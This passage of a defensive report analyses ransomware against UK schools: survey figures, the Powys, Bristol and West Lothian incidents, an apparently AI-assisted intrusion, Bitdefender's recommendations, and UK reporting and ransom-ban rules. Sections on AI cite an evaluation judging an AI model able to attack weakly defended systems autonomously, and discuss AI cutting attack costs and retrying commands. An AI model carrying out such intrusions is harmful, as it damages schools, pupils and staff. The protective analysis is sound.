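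We can learn little about ransomware from the figures of 49% and 73%, because they cover any breach or attack, including phishing emails that nobody falls for. Some interviewees had stopped counting these emails because they were so common. The 6% figure for ransomware is a share of the 163 secondary schools that had noticed a breach or attack, so it represents about ten schools, or 4% to 5% of all those surveyed. With a sample this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. About 16 times as many secondary schools reported phishing as ransomware. DSIT counts attacks as well as breaches, so some of the ten schools may have stopped the ransomware before it encrypted anything.

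None of 273 primary schools reported ransomware, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The survey included too few colleges to give them a separate ransomware figure, but about 11 of 82 colleges and universities combined, or 13%, reported it.

Schools also reported harm much less often than attacks. Of the secondary schools that had noticed a breach or attack, 20% reported some harm to their systems. That is about 15% of all secondary schools, compared with about 6% of all primary schools.

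Ofqual's more recent poll gives a lower figure. The polling company Teacher Tapp carried it out in July 2026. Greensheets' *Schools’ cyber security improving, but leaders urged to do more* (2026) gives the sample as 3,775 secondary teachers and more than 2,000 schools. The poll found that 27% of schools had a cyber incident in the 2025–26 school year, down from 29% a year earlier and 34% two years earlier. Of the schools affected, 66% recovered immediately, up from 55%.

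DSIT's figure for secondary schools rose from 60% to 73% over roughly the same time that Ofqual's fell. The two trends are compatible. DSIT asked whether the institution had identified any breach or attack, and its respondents could include IT staff who see the blocked emails. Most teachers hear about an incident only if it disrupts their work. More attempts and fewer disruptions would produce both trends, and so would better detection. The surveys also covered different periods, as DSIT's interviews ended in December 2025 and Ofqual's poll covered the school year to July 2026.

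An earlier Ofqual poll gives a rough check on how many incidents are serious. Tes reports that, for the 2024–25 school year, 9% of teachers agreed that the attack on their school or college had been critically damaging, and another 2% strongly agreed. If these are shares of teachers at affected schools, about 3% of all schools had a critically damaging attack that year (11% of 29%). That is close to the ransomware estimate from DSIT's survey, although not every damaging attack involves ransomware.

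SWGfL's *Cyber Breaches Survey Webinar*, an online safety charity's summary of a panel on DSIT's findings, describes a growing risk, particularly in secondary schools. The panel included representatives of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and receives breach reports from schools. However, the panel was discussing DSIT's survey, so the summary is not separate evidence of a rise. Sophos (2026) surveyed 226 IT and security leaders in education, 131 of them in institutions for under-18s. All had suffered ransomware in the past year, so the survey can help explain how attacks unfold but cannot show how common they are.

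### Other attacks on UK schools

Ransomware hit the education network of West Lothian Council in Scotland in May 2025. The council was still updating families about stolen data in March 2026, according to *Ransomware in education* (Alex, 2026), a post for Everything ICT, a firm that helps schools buy technology.

In April 2026, an attack affected 13 schools in Powys, mid Wales. Luxon (2026), in *Students and staff targeted in cyber attack on mid Wales schools*, reports that the intruders took personal data about pupils, staff and others connected to one school. Powys County Council said it had contained the incident quickly, but it did not announce the theft until 4 June. It told parents that schools remained open and that there was no evidence that the attack had affected their daily operation. It would not describe the stolen data publicly because it was sensitive, and it was directly contacting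 people who might need support.

The Bristol theft began with an attack on 29 September 2026 on a platform called Trading with Schools, and became public in the same week as Bitdefender's report. Woollacott (2026), in *320,000 school files published on dark web after attack on education platform*, reports that at least 39 schools used the platform for scheduling, lesson plans, staff records and payroll. More than a month after the attack, Bristol City Council officers were still working through the files and could not confirm exactly which schools and people were affected. The council advised parents to watch for phishing.

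The West Lothian attack is the clearest case of ransomware among the three, since the reports from Powys and Bristol describe stolen data. But in all three cases, a single incident affected a group of schools through IT that they shared or that their council provided. A Bristol school could therefore have lost data even if its own security was excellent.

Closures seem to be rare. One teacher in Ofqual's 2026 poll said police temporarily closed their school after an incident, and another reported losing the network and email entirely. The coverage named neither school. Even without a closure, the damage can be serious. Ofqual told Tes in 2025 that some schools had lost whole classes' coursework and faced weeks of disruption.

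Recovery time depends on what counts as recovery. Two-thirds of the affected schools in Ofqual's poll recovered immediately, which suggests that most incidents were minor. After a serious attack, a school may be teaching normally within days and still be dealing with stolen records a year later. A Department for Education case study of an attack on the Fylde Coast academy trust shows how hard both timescales are to predict. Leaders avoided giving parents fixed dates for recovery, and towards the end of the investigation the trust announced that personal data had appeared on the dark web, which ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach.

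### Do criminals choose schools?

Kampouris and Jenkins call schools, colleges and universities "valuable targets". A criminal might pick them because parents would be horrified to see safeguarding records published, which gives an extortionist leverage, and because a school can't postpone the start of term or an exam. Secondary schools also report ransomware more often than businesses. In DSIT's survey, 3% of the businesses that had noticed a breach or attack reported ransomware, or a little over 1% of all businesses, compared with 4% to 5% of secondary schools.

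Size may explain much of that gap. A typical business has a handful of computers, while a secondary school has hundreds. Primary schools also hold children's records, and fewer of them have a policy of updating software quickly, yet none of the 273 reported ransomware. Colleges and universities, which have the largest networks and mostly adult students, reported the most. This pattern fits the number of users and machines better than the idea that criminals are after sensitive records about children. Smaller schools may also be worse at recognising attacks, but ransomware is hard to overlook once it has locked the files.

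Known cases also suggest opportunism. In 2023, Enfield Council's *Ryshida Ransonware Attack and Remediation Activity for Schools* warned that the Rhysida group had attacked a school in the London borough through a known flaw in PaperCut, a print management program. The council linked the same group to an earlier attack on a school in Dorset. A criminal who scans the internet for one flaw will find whoever uses that program, and schools are likely users of PaperCut because they print a lot. The attacks could therefore have been opportunistic, though Rhysida may have been looking for schools.

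Schools are also unreliable payers. The REvil group attacked the Harris Federation, a large academy trust, in the same month as the attack on the trust near Bristol, and reportedly neither trust paid. Dissent reports that Harris's negotiator stopped replying while the demand still stood at $1.5 million, and that the trust did not return to the talks after REvil published data.

Criminals usually gather access in bulk before picking victims, so they can find a school by chance and then choose to attack it. The 3AM case fits this pattern. The group shows no special interest in education, but once inside the school network, the affiliate spent days extending its access and copied financial files. Someone had evidently decided that this victim was worth the effort, and the known thefts suggest more interest in its money than in its pupils.

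### Does AI make small schools worth attacking?

If criminals already have access to more networks than they use, their choice of which to attack depends partly on the cost of each attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an affiliate values an hour of work at £100 and needs 12 hours for each victim, a cost of £1,200. A small school with a 5% chance of paying £10,000 brings in £500 on average, so the affiliate ignores it. If an AI model cuts the human work to four hours, the cost falls to £400 and the school becomes worth attacking. The same reasoning applies to any victim whose expected payment is just below the cost of an attack.

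POST cites an April 2026 evaluation in which the UK government's AI Security Institute judged a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" autonomously. Many school networks would fit that description. Campus Technology reports a similar concern from the security company NCC Group that AI agents could make ransomware easier to scale and harder to contain.

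The effect will probably be smaller than the calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, an affiliate who saves eight hours on a school can use them to attack a richer victim, and will turn to small schools only when better targets run out. Second, a school that cannot or will not pay is a poor target however easily the attacker got in. Criminals could respond by sending low ransom demands to many schools at once and automating the negotiation.

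The 3AM attack is weak evidence that small victims have become worth attacking. The affiliate could apparently have attacked the schools' IT systems without AI. The grouping of the schools probably mattered more than AI, because it turned several modest victims into one larger one.

Primary schools, the smallest institutions in DSIT's survey, would be the best place to look for a change. None of those questioned in late 2025 reported ransomware. If AI is making small victims profitable, the share of primary schools reporting ransomware should rise, and faster than the share of universities, which were already worth attacking. But with samples of about 270, the survey would probably miss an increase from zero to 1%.

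## What defensive advice followed, and would it have stopped this attack?

Coker lists five recommendations from Bitdefender. None deals with how the attacker got in, since Bitdefender never found that out, so at best they would have limited the damage. Keeping the domains' administrator passwords separate and restricting remote commands would probably have helped most, because these steps could have confined the attack to one domain. An offline backup would have made recovery easier but would not have prevented the theft of the 40 files.

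### Separate administrators for separate domains

Bitdefender advises organisations to keep each domain's administrative accounts separate and never to store privileged credentials for several domains in one place. An attacker who steals one domain's passwords then has to break into the next domain from scratch. Microsoft's *Implementing Least-Privilege Administrative Models* similarly rules out giving an account with administrator rights over a domain elevated rights in another forest, even if a trust links the two forests.

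An intruder will not follow such a rule, so the recommendation would have helped only by keeping the attacker from collecting powerful credentials for all three school domains. If those credentials all came from one backup server, preventing this would have required a separate backup server for each domain, holding only that domain's passwords.

The main burden is staff time. Microsoft recommends dividing a network into three tiers with different levels of privilege, so that a password stolen from an ordinary computer doesn't work on the most important servers. In another post, Microsoft says that anyone with administrator rights needs a separate administrator account for each tier. On a network with three domains, a technician who looked after everything would need nine administrator accounts as well as an ordinary one. Three administrator accounts, one for each domain, would have given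 much of the benefit in this case.

Technicians with that many passwords will want a password manager, which could become the "one place" that Bitdefender warns against. The estate could keep a separate password store for each domain, but staff would be tempted to merge them.

Others share Bitdefender's concern about this part of Windows. Microsoft's incident response team lists insecure trust configuration among the common weaknesses it finds in Active Directory. NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*, issued with Australian and other partners, covers 17 common techniques for attacking Active Directory and attributes its vulnerability partly to permissive default settings.

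### Backups as a target

Bitdefender's second recommendation is to treat backup systems as a target and review the backup strategy "for malicious intent". A school planning for accidents checks whether it could restore a broken server or a file deleted by mistake. It also needs to consider what an intruder with an administrator's password could do to the backups. On 10 September, the intruder in the school estate read the passwords stored in the backup system, and on 19 September they deleted system-state backups.

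The NCSC's *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* gives more specific advice on protecting backup systems. Ideally, administrators should manage them from computers reserved for that purpose, and hardware firewalls should admit only approved network addresses. Administrators should also use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. These measures would have made the backup server harder to reach, but they would have done less against an attacker who already controlled it, because they could probably decrypt the stored passwords without logging in to the backup program.

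James L writes in *Offline backups in an online world* that the NCSC has seen numerous incidents in which ransomware encrypted both the original data and the USB and network drives that held the backups. Attackers have also compromised connected cloud storage. The Department for Education therefore advises schools to keep at least one backup disconnected. This is part of the "3-2-1" rule: three copies, on two kinds of storage, with one off-site.

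Councils can use immutable backups instead of offline ones, according to the *Overview of offline backup best practice* from MHCLG, the government department responsible for local government. Nobody can change or delete an immutable backup for a set period.

A school also has to keep old backups long enough. If the estate had kept seven daily copies, the oldest on 19 September would have dated from about 12 September, two days after the first recorded activity. Restoring a domain's directory from a copy made after 14 September could also have brought back a rogue administrator account. The NCSC's example of a suitable policy is to keep daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. Under that policy, the estate would have had copies from August, although the attacker may have broken in before the first recorded activity.

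Disconnecting a drive is cheap but easy to forget. At ten minutes a day over 190 school days, it would take a technician about 32 hours a year at each site. An immutable cloud backup avoids the daily chore but usually requires a paid subscription. With either method, staff need time to practise restoring data, because an untested backup may not work.

### Remote commands between machines

Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, compared the inside of many networks to an open-plan office. Organisations had become fairly good at guarding the network's edge, but an intruder who got in could often move around easily. Bitdefender's third recommendation, to restrict remote execution and administrative shares, addresses this kind of movement. Administrative shares are hidden network folders that let an administrator reach another machine's disks.

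The simplest restriction is a firewall on each machine that allows remote management only from the few computers technicians use. Microsoft lists limiting inbound traffic with Windows' own firewall as one of three fundamental protections against an intruder spreading through a network, and the NCSC advises organisations to refuse inbound connections by default. The NCSC also recommends segmentation, dividing a network into smaller ones and controlling the traffic between them. An estate with several schools could segment its network by school.

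These restrictions could have interrupted the attack twice. On 12 and 13 September the attacker had valid administrator credentials, but a firewall would have blocked the connection before the target machine checked the password. On 19 September the attacker would have had much more trouble reaching 50 machines from the unmanaged host.

Backup servers are an exception, however, because they have to connect to the machines they copy, sometimes through the same administrative shares. If the attacker was working from the backup server, the firewalls might have allowed the connections. The restrictions would also have helped much less after 14 September, since a domain administrator can usually change firewall settings across the whole domain.

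Windows includes the firewall, so the main burdens on the school would be staff time and disruption. Technicians would have to check which programs need remote management before blocking it. A mistake could stop software updates, remote support or the program a teacher uses to see pupils' screens. Schools that hire an outside IT provider would also need to agree with the provider which of its computers may connect.

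### Command interpreters

A command interpreter, or shell, is a program such as PowerShell that runs typed or scripted commands. Bitdefender recommends blocking interpreters on machines that never use them. The intruder would then have to find another tool, bring one in or move to a different machine, and any attempt to start a blocked program would be a useful warning.

Bitdefender's own data shows the difficulty. Its study, which Zugec described in The Hacker News (2025), found built-in tools in 84% of high-severity attacks. The researchers examined whole chains of commands, not single alerts, and compared them with 90 days of legitimate use. SiliconANGLE's *Bitdefender report finds 84% of major attacks now involve legitimate tools* (2025) dates the study's release to 3 June 2025 and reports a similar figure of 85% from Bitdefender's managed monitoring service.

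The same tools were also common in ordinary work. Bitdefender found PowerShell activity on 73% of endpoints, far more than it had expected, partly because third-party programs run PowerShell in the background. Blocking it outright would therefore suit at most about 27% of the machines in that sample. Schools may differ from Bitdefender's business customers, but the most important machines in this attack were servers, where administrators are especially likely to use PowerShell.

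A few built-in tools, including *mshta* and *bitsadmin*, appeared in attacks but rarely in legitimate administration, so a school could block them with little disruption. That would not have helped here, because Baciu names neither among the tools the attacker used. The attacker used PowerShell, *reg*, *netsh* and *rundll32*, which are four of the five most abused tools in the study, and *netsh* appeared in a third of major attacks.

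The attacker switched from PowerShell to *wmic* on 13 September, and blocking only PowerShell would probably have caused that switch earlier. Zugec found that many ordinary programs use *wmic* to collect information about a computer, so blocking it everywhere could break them.

A narrower rule that only stopped SQL Server from starting a shell might have been more useful. It would have targeted the unusual behaviour seen on 12 and 13 September and left administrators free to use PowerShell. Staff would still have needed to test it, because some legitimate database jobs start other programs.

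### An agent on every machine

The last recommendation is to install an endpoint agent on every machine, including unmanaged hosts like the one the school attacker used to reach 50 other machines. Many agents can disconnect an infected computer from the network as well as record and block activity.

Sophos cites Microsoft figures that strongly support protecting every machine. In Microsoft's 2024 report, 70% of successful ransomware attacks run by people involved remote encryption, in which one machine encrypts files on another over the network. Of these, 92% started from unmanaged devices. Security software on the target finds no malicious program to stop because the program runs on the other machine. A school could therefore protect its file server and still have its files encrypted from a computer it had overlooked.

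It is unclear whether this happened in the school estate. The attempts to remove agents suggest that the attacker wanted to run the encryptor on the target machines, since remote encryption would have made removing the agents less necessary. An agent on the unmanaged host might have detected the connections and blocked the attacker's tools, but the attacker might have found another unprotected machine.

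This is probably the most expensive recommendation for schools. Agents usually require a licence for each machine, and the oldest computers may not run them. Staff first have to find every device, including forgotten ones. Schools cannot easily put an agent on a teacher's own laptop, so they may need a separate network for personal devices that can't reach the servers.

Somebody also has to read the agents' warnings. Sophos (2025) compared attacks on customers of its monitoring service with attacks handled by its emergency response team, and concluded that active monitoring has measurable value. Sophos sells such monitoring, but its conclusion is plausible. Small schools often have nobody to do this work, and Education Week (2025) describes the same problem in American school districts, which face increasingly sophisticated attacks with very limited budgets and few trained staff.

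### Signs that staff could have noticed

Baciu suggests setting an alert for new trusts, which is simple because Windows can record the change and a monitoring program can then send a message. New trusts are rare, so there should be few false alarms, and a technician could check an alert by asking a colleague. Alerts should go to a phone or an outside monitoring team, because an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete messages and logs inside the network.

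A new domain administrator account would have been an even better warning in this case. The attacker created two on Monday 14 September, five days before joining the domains. Schools set up many accounts each September, but very few of those accounts need control of a whole domain.

The retries are harder to use for detection. Each failed command gives defenders another chance to notice an attack, and Ladner writes that repeated attempts make AI-run attacks "loud" and easy to detect. But the timed retries in the school estate covered about 15 minutes, and faulty scripts and monitoring programs also repeat failed commands, sometimes for months. A more specific alert would trigger when one account sent several different remote commands to the same machine within a few minutes, soon after earlier ones had failed. An attacker could avoid it by telling the model to wait longer between attempts.

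Even a good alert of this kind would catch only some AI-driven intruders. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so defenders should not count on attacks remaining easy to detect. The alert would also catch some human intruders, which is fine because a school needs to know that someone is attacking it and can work out later whether AI was involved.

Coker quotes the researchers' advice to hunt for unusual use of the registry to carry data. In a hunt, an analyst searches stored records for signs of an intruder without waiting for an alert. Ordinary programs change the registry constantly, so the analyst would look for unusually large blocks of data that one process writes and another soon reads, especially around the time of a remote command. This requires detailed logs and someone who knows what is normal on the network, so it is more realistic for a monitoring company than for a school's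 only technician.

Attempts to delete backups are easier to recognise. Google Cloud advises defenders to look for suspicious commands to Windows' own backup tool. But the attacker deleted the system-state backups on the school network on the last day, so this alert might have come only minutes before the encryption.

### How long staff had to respond

The recorded intrusion lasted nine days, but how much of that time staff could have used depends on which sign they noticed. The table assumes that each event produced an alert and that somebody read it the next working day.

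| Event | Date | Alert read | Time left before the day of encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of backup passwords | Thursday 10 September | Friday 11 September | 8 days |
| Remote commands and retries | 12–13 September | Monday 14 September | 5 days |
| New domain administrators | Monday 14 September | Tuesday 15 September | 4 days |
| New trusts between domains | Saturday 19 September | Monday 21 September | None (2 days late) |

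Detecting the password theft would have given defenders the most time to respond, but it is the hardest event in the table to detect because the backup program decrypts the same passwords in normal use. The new administrators were much easier to spot, and noticing them would still have left four days.

After the first trust, the attacker needed about three hours to gain access across the estate. An alert read the next morning would have been too late, even if somebody had been working on the Sunday. If a technician had needed an hour to confirm that the trust was hostile, disable the rogue accounts and disconnect the schools from each other, that would have left two hours to notice the alert. Checking messages every four hours would have given about a 50% chance of seeing it in time, compared with 17% for checking every 12 hours and about 8% for checking once a day.

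These figures assume that the attack could have started at any point between two checks, and the alert went out with the first trust. Coker does not say how long after the three-hour window encryption started, so staff may have had slightly longer to save the files.

Even if staff had removed the trusts, the attacker's earlier credentials for the three domains would still have worked. Staff would also have needed to disable both rogue accounts, change the stolen passwords and close off the unmanaged host. One technician could hardly have done all this in an hour, so the most urgent step would have been to disconnect the schools and the most important servers.

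An automatic response could be quicker. Monitoring software could disable any new administrator account until a second person approved it, or cut the links between schools when a new trust appeared. But it might react to a legitimate change and leave several schools without registers or email. For events as rare as new trusts, occasional disruption may be acceptable. Automatically disconnecting a machine after a few failed commands would be much harder to justify.

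### Does AI change which defences matter?

Bitdefender considered the attacker's main techniques familiar from earlier ransomware attacks. The 84% figure supports this for built-in tools, but it comes from Bitdefender's own customers and counts any attack that involved such a tool, even if the tool made little difference. The 85% figure also comes from Bitdefender, so it does not independently confirm the 84% figure. The study cannot show how often blocking the tools would have stopped an attack.

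*The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Richard Horne of the NCSC, who takes a similar view of AI attacks in general. He blames the expected rise in incidents on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, not on new methods invented by AI. A password that an intruder cannot find or a disk that nobody has plugged in protects against an AI model just as it does against a person.

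The school attack was slow enough that staff could have acted on some of the earlier signs. If the attacker had done everything in ten hours on a Saturday, roughly the pace of the multi-model attack that Unit 42 described, staff returning on Monday would have seen every alert in the table too late. AI may make attacks faster still, but they were already speeding up without it. Sophos's 2025 report found another fall in dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before somebody detects the attack.

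AI also weakens defences that work mainly by being tedious to get around. Suppose each failed attempt takes an intruder five minutes, and the intruder gives up after an hour, or 12 attempts. A model that tries once a minute makes 60 attempts in the same hour, while the intruder does something else. Domain trusts are fiddly to configure, which may once have discouraged some intruders, but a school should no longer count on that. A firewall that refuses every connection from an unapproved machine is better protection, because it blocks those connections however many times the intruder tries.

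The case for the five recommendations would be nearly the same if no AI had been involved. If hybrid attacks spread, schools should rely more on measures that work without anyone watching, such as firewalls and offline backups, and less on someone reading a warning in time.

### Bitdefender's products and the independent guidance

Two of the five recommendations favour products that Bitdefender sells. The advice to put an agent on every machine fits the "easy-to-deploy agent" it markets to schools. The advice on interpreters fits PHASR, which learns how each user normally works and restricts risky programs or risky actions within them. Zugec openly states that the company did the 84% study to support PHASR's development. When Bitdefender announced PHASR, it said that 70% of cyberattacks use built-in tools, without limiting the figure to high-severity attacks as the study did.

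Despite the commercial interest, PHASR is a reasonable answer to the problem that Zugec found, since it can let PowerShell run ordinary scripts but block encrypted commands. Schools could instead use tools that the NCSC suggests, such as AppLocker, a Windows feature that lets an organisation choose which programs may run, and PowerShell's Constrained Language mode, which keeps basic commands but disables many of the functions that attackers use. These need more manual setup, and Constrained Language mode doesn't block *wmic* or *netsh*.

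The independent guidance overlaps with much of Bitdefender's advice. The ICO's *Malware and ransomware* also calls for effective local firewalls, consistent control over which programs may run, and better protection of the domain administrator account. The clearest difference is over security software, where the NCSC tells organisations to "consider whether" antivirus products are necessary, while Bitdefender wants an agent on every machine. But modern agents do more than antivirus programs, and the unmanaged host in this case is a good argument for Bitdefender's position.

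Bitdefender's five recommendations don't include multi-factor authentication, though both the NCSC and the ICO advise it. The NCSC wants it at every point where people can connect to a network from outside. It would probably have been the best defence if the attacker entered the school network with a stolen password, but prompt updates would have mattered more if the attacker used a software flaw. Multi-factor authentication would have helped less after the break-in, because Windows' remote management services normally accept a valid password without requiring a second proof of identity.

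The list also never explicitly mentions an offline backup, although a review of the backup strategy should lead to one. The NCSC is more direct and calls up-to-date backups the most effective way to recover from ransomware. It also advises organisations to scan backups for malware before restoring them and to rehearse what they would do if both their own systems and their cloud backups were unusable.

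A school with one technician and little money could reasonably start with multi-factor authentication for remote access, an offline backup and an alert for new domain administrators. If it shares a backup system with other schools, it should also ask whose passwords that system stores. It could do all this before buying anything from Bitdefender. It should then spend what it can on finding and protecting its unmanaged machines.

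## What do UK authorities require of schools, and what help do they offer?

Most of what the government expects of schools on cyber security is guidance, with a narrower set of firm duties. Schools across the UK must report a personal data breach within 72 hours if it puts people at risk, and academy trusts in England are not allowed to pay a ransom. On 3 December 2026 the government announced a ban on ransom payments by schools, councils and hospitals, but it is not yet law.

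Each UK nation runs its own education system, so the Department for Education's rules apply only in England. Bitdefender did not say which nation the 3AM victim was in, so it is unclear whether those rules applied to it. The Welsh Government publishes its own digital standards for schools. Councils run nearly all state schools in Scotland, and a national service supplies most school IT in Northern Ireland, so schools in those two nations make fewer security decisions themselves. Data protection law and the NCSC's remit cover all four nations.

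### The cyber security standard in England

The Department for Education first published cyber security standards for schools and colleges in October 2022. Cyber security is now one of six core standards that it wants them to meet by 2030; others include broadband and web filtering. Most parts of the *Cyber security* standard already apply, despite the 2030 date. Under the spring 2026 text, schools should already have firewalls and anti-malware software, control who can open what, install updates promptly and report attacks. The instruction on backups is "You must backup your data now".

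The department revised the standard on 24 June 2026 to match new requirements for Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, according to govukdiff (2026), a site that records changes to government web pages. Heimdal, a company that sells security software, thinks the update added no new expectations but left schools less room for lapses in meeting the existing ones. Colleges must hold the certificate to receive funding, but it is optional for schools.

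Several requirements relate to the weaknesses in the 3AM case. Schools should put centrally managed, actively monitored anti-malware software on every device, which would leave no host unmanaged. They should follow the 3-2-1 rule for backups and make the copies immutable. IT staff who handle sensitive data must use multi-factor authentication, and they have 14 days to fix flaws the software's maker rates critical or high-risk.

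A senior leader or trustee must also approve new administrator rights before technicians grant them. Under this rule, anyone who checked would easily have recognised the attacker's two new domain administrator accounts as rogue. But the standard calls for a review of accounts every term, and the attacker encrypted the machines five days after creating the accounts. The standard does not mention domain trusts or the passwords that backup software stores, so a school could comply fully and still have the weakness that the attacker exploited first.

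The standard is not law, so its force depends on other documents. Academy trusts must follow the Academy Trust Handbook, which sets financial and governance rules, as a condition of funding. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway's *What's new in the Academy Trust Handbook 2026?* (2026), the new edition says trusts should be working towards the digital standards, whereas the previous one said they should understand how far they met them. SWGfL notes that England's safeguarding guidance for schools, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, now refers to the cyber standards too. A school that neglects them could therefore face questions about child protection as well as IT.

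### Conditions for cyber cover

The rules on backups have more practical force, because a school that ignores them can lose its cover for an attack. State schools in England can join the Risk Protection Arrangement (RPA), a government scheme that pays for losses in place of commercial insurance and costs £29 per pupil a year. Under the Department for Education's *Risk Protection Arrangement (RPA) for Academy Trusts Membership rules* (2026), a trust that claims for a cyber incident must show that it met four conditions:

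- Its backups meet the department's standard.
- All employees and governors with access to its IT system take NCSC training every year.
- It has registered with Police CyberAlarm, a free police service that looks for suspicious traffic at the edge of a network.
- It has a cyber response plan.

The backup condition is unclear because three official sources word it differently. The membership rules quote only the 3-2-1 rule, while the standard also calls for immutable copies. *DfE Risk Protection Arrangement (RPA)*, a summary on the Department for Education's cyber security hub, lists "offline backups". A school with three copies that are all online might satisfy the membership rules but not the summary, so it is safest to meet all three versions.

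Members get a 24-hour helpline, a forensic investigation and help with rebuilding servers. The scheme also pays the extra costs of keeping a school running for up to 90 days. It covers up to £250,000 a year for a single member, but three or more members with connected networks share a limit of £750,000. If one attack hit ten connected member schools, the shared limit would come to £75,000 per school, less than a third of what a school on its own network could claim. An estate like the one 3AM attacked could be in this position.

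The rules exclude ransom payments, the cost of negotiating with criminals, and response costs that arise before the claims handler has accepted the claim in writing. A school that hires a specialist firm without calling the helpline may therefore have to pay for it from its own budget.

### Free services and training

Schools can use the NCSC's free services without joining the RPA. The agency provides training for school staff, information cards, a tool for checking email security and an online exercise in which staff practise responding to an attack. It also runs an early warning service that alerts organisations to signs of malicious activity on their networks.

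The training would have been useful if the 3AM affiliate got in by phishing. Early warnings rely mainly on signs visible from outside, such as a school's computer contacting a server that criminals are known to use. They might have picked up the upload of the 40 files, but probably not the commands the attacker sent between school machines. The exercise may be the most useful of these services for a small school, since staff who have rehearsed disconnecting a network will do it faster.

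For longer-term planning, the Department for Education's *Plan technology for your school* (2026) describes a service that compares a school's equipment and practices with the standards and recommends what to improve next. The service can identify a missing backup, but the school has to find the money and staff to fix the problem.

### Whom to tell after an attack

Under the department's standard, anyone who suspects an attack should tell IT support and the senior leader responsible for technology. IT support and that leader then start the response plan, contain the damage and inform the head, governors, data protection officer and safeguarding lead. The school should then consider which outside bodies to contact.

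| Whom to tell | When |
|---|---|
| Report Fraud, the national reporting service for fraud and cyber crime | After a security breach or other damage |
| The Department for Education's sector cyber team | After a security breach or other damage |
| The RPA or a commercial insurer | Before spending money on outside help |
| The NCSC | If the attack closes a school for a long time, closes more than one school or does serious financial damage |
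| The ICO | Within 72 hours, if a personal data breach puts people at risk |

Schools in Scotland report the crime to Police Scotland instead of Report Fraud, and the education department's team serves England. The duty to tell the ICO is the same everywhere in the UK.

The standard mentions the 72-hour rule only for a "high risk" breach, which is narrower than the law. A school must report a personal data breach to the ICO unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the school must also tell the people affected. Encryption can count as a breach even if the attacker copied nothing, because the school has lost access to the data.

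The 72 hours run from when the school becomes aware of the breach, and weekends count. If staff at the estate found the locked machines at 8 a.m. on Monday 21 September, they had until 8 a.m. on Thursday. Few schools could work out by then which files an attacker had taken, so the law lets them report what they know and send the details later.

### What the rules say about paying

Paragraph 6.15 of the Department for Education's *Academy trust handbook 2025* (2025) already bans academy trusts in England from paying ransoms: "Trusts must not pay any cyber ransom demands". Its stated reasons are that payment does not guarantee the return of data or services and is likely to lead to repeat attacks. An earlier edition, ESFA's *Part 6*, from when the Education and Skills Funding Agency oversaw trusts, allowed them to pay with the agency's permission.

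The 2025 edition was still in force when the 3AM affiliate encrypted the school machines. Its replacement took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the Department for Education's *Letter to accounting officers* (2026). If the victim was an English academy trust, it therefore could not lawfully have paid a ransom under its funding terms. Ward Hadaway's list of changes in the new edition does not include the ransom rule, so the prohibition presumably continues. The handbook does not apply to council-maintained schools.

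The government now plans to put a wider ban into law. The Cabinet Office said in a press release of 3 December, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), that schools, councils and hospitals would have to refuse ransom demands. Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, describes the ban as covering public sector organisations and providers of critical infrastructure. On that wording, fee-paying schools could probably still pay ransoms.

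The ban will form part of a National Cyber Action Plan due in December, and ministers intend to legislate through a forthcoming National Security Bill. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government has scaled back an earlier proposal to make every victim report an attack. Only medium and large organisations would have to report, first within 72 hours of discovering an attack and again after 28 days. Officials have dropped a plan to require victims to get a licence before paying, so organisations outside the ban would disclose a payment only after making it.

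If the bill uses the usual 50-employee threshold for a medium-sized organisation, most secondary schools and academy trusts would have to report, but many small primary schools would not. A school could then face two 72-hour deadlines after one attack, one for the ransomware and one for the personal data.

### Would a ban protect schools?

Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that criminals will lose interest in victims who cannot pay. In the insurance trade article *From ransom ban to risk reality*, Garlick adds the moral aim of keeping public money from funding organised crime. Ethan Godlieb, a cyber specialist interviewed for the article, warned that the reality is far more complex.

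Deterrence works only if criminals know about the ban and believe that schools will obey it. An affiliate who collects access to networks in bulk may not know whether a British victim is a state school, let alone know its funding rules. Criminals would be more likely to notice a well-publicised law covering the whole public sector than a paragraph in a handbook for academy trusts. There seem to be no published figures on whether the existing ban has reduced attacks on academies.

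A ban on ransom payments would do the most harm to schools that have lost their backups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attacked school in five would pay, and that paying cuts the disruption from ten days to seven. Average disruption is then 9.4 days per attack. A ban would raise it to ten, so attacks would have to fall by 6% to keep total disruption across schools from rising. If only one school in 50 would pay, a fall of 0.6% would be enough, but criminals would also lose far less income and have less reason to choose other targets. A ban would therefore do little good or harm if schools already rarely pay.

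The harm is also spread unevenly, which the average doesn't show. A school with no usable backup might need months to rebuild its records, and a pupil who has lost coursework doesn't benefit from fewer attacks on other schools. This is a stronger objection to a ban on payments than the one about leaked data. A school that pays to stop publication gets only a promise from criminals, who can keep their copies. Some heads might still want to pay if the files described children at risk, and a ban would take that decision away from them.

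On balance, the payment ban is reasonable for schools, since paying does not reliably fix the problem and the RPA does not fund it. The ban would be fairer if schools got more help to recover, particularly connected schools that share one claims limit. Criminals may also respond by stealing data to sell or use in fraud, which the ban would not prevent.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

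The government introduced this separate bill in November 2025 to update security rules for essential services such as energy, transport, water and health care. As introduced, it does not cover schools, but it could affect them indirectly. It would regulate medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT, and many schools rely on such companies.

Those companies would have to give initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours, submit a fuller report within 72 hours, and tell customers who are likely to be affected. A school could then learn sooner that an intruder had reached its IT provider. But the rules would generally not cover small providers or a trust's own central IT team.

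### Official action and the 3AM disclosure

The Record, the news site Martin writes for, first reported the proposals behind the payment ban more than two years ago, so the ban is not a response to the 3AM report. The June update to the school standard also came before the attack.

If the victim was in England and followed the standard, it would have told the Department for Education in September, about six weeks before Bitdefender published its analysis. It probably also had to tell the ICO, wherever in the UK it was. Officials could therefore have investigated or helped the schools without any public statement.
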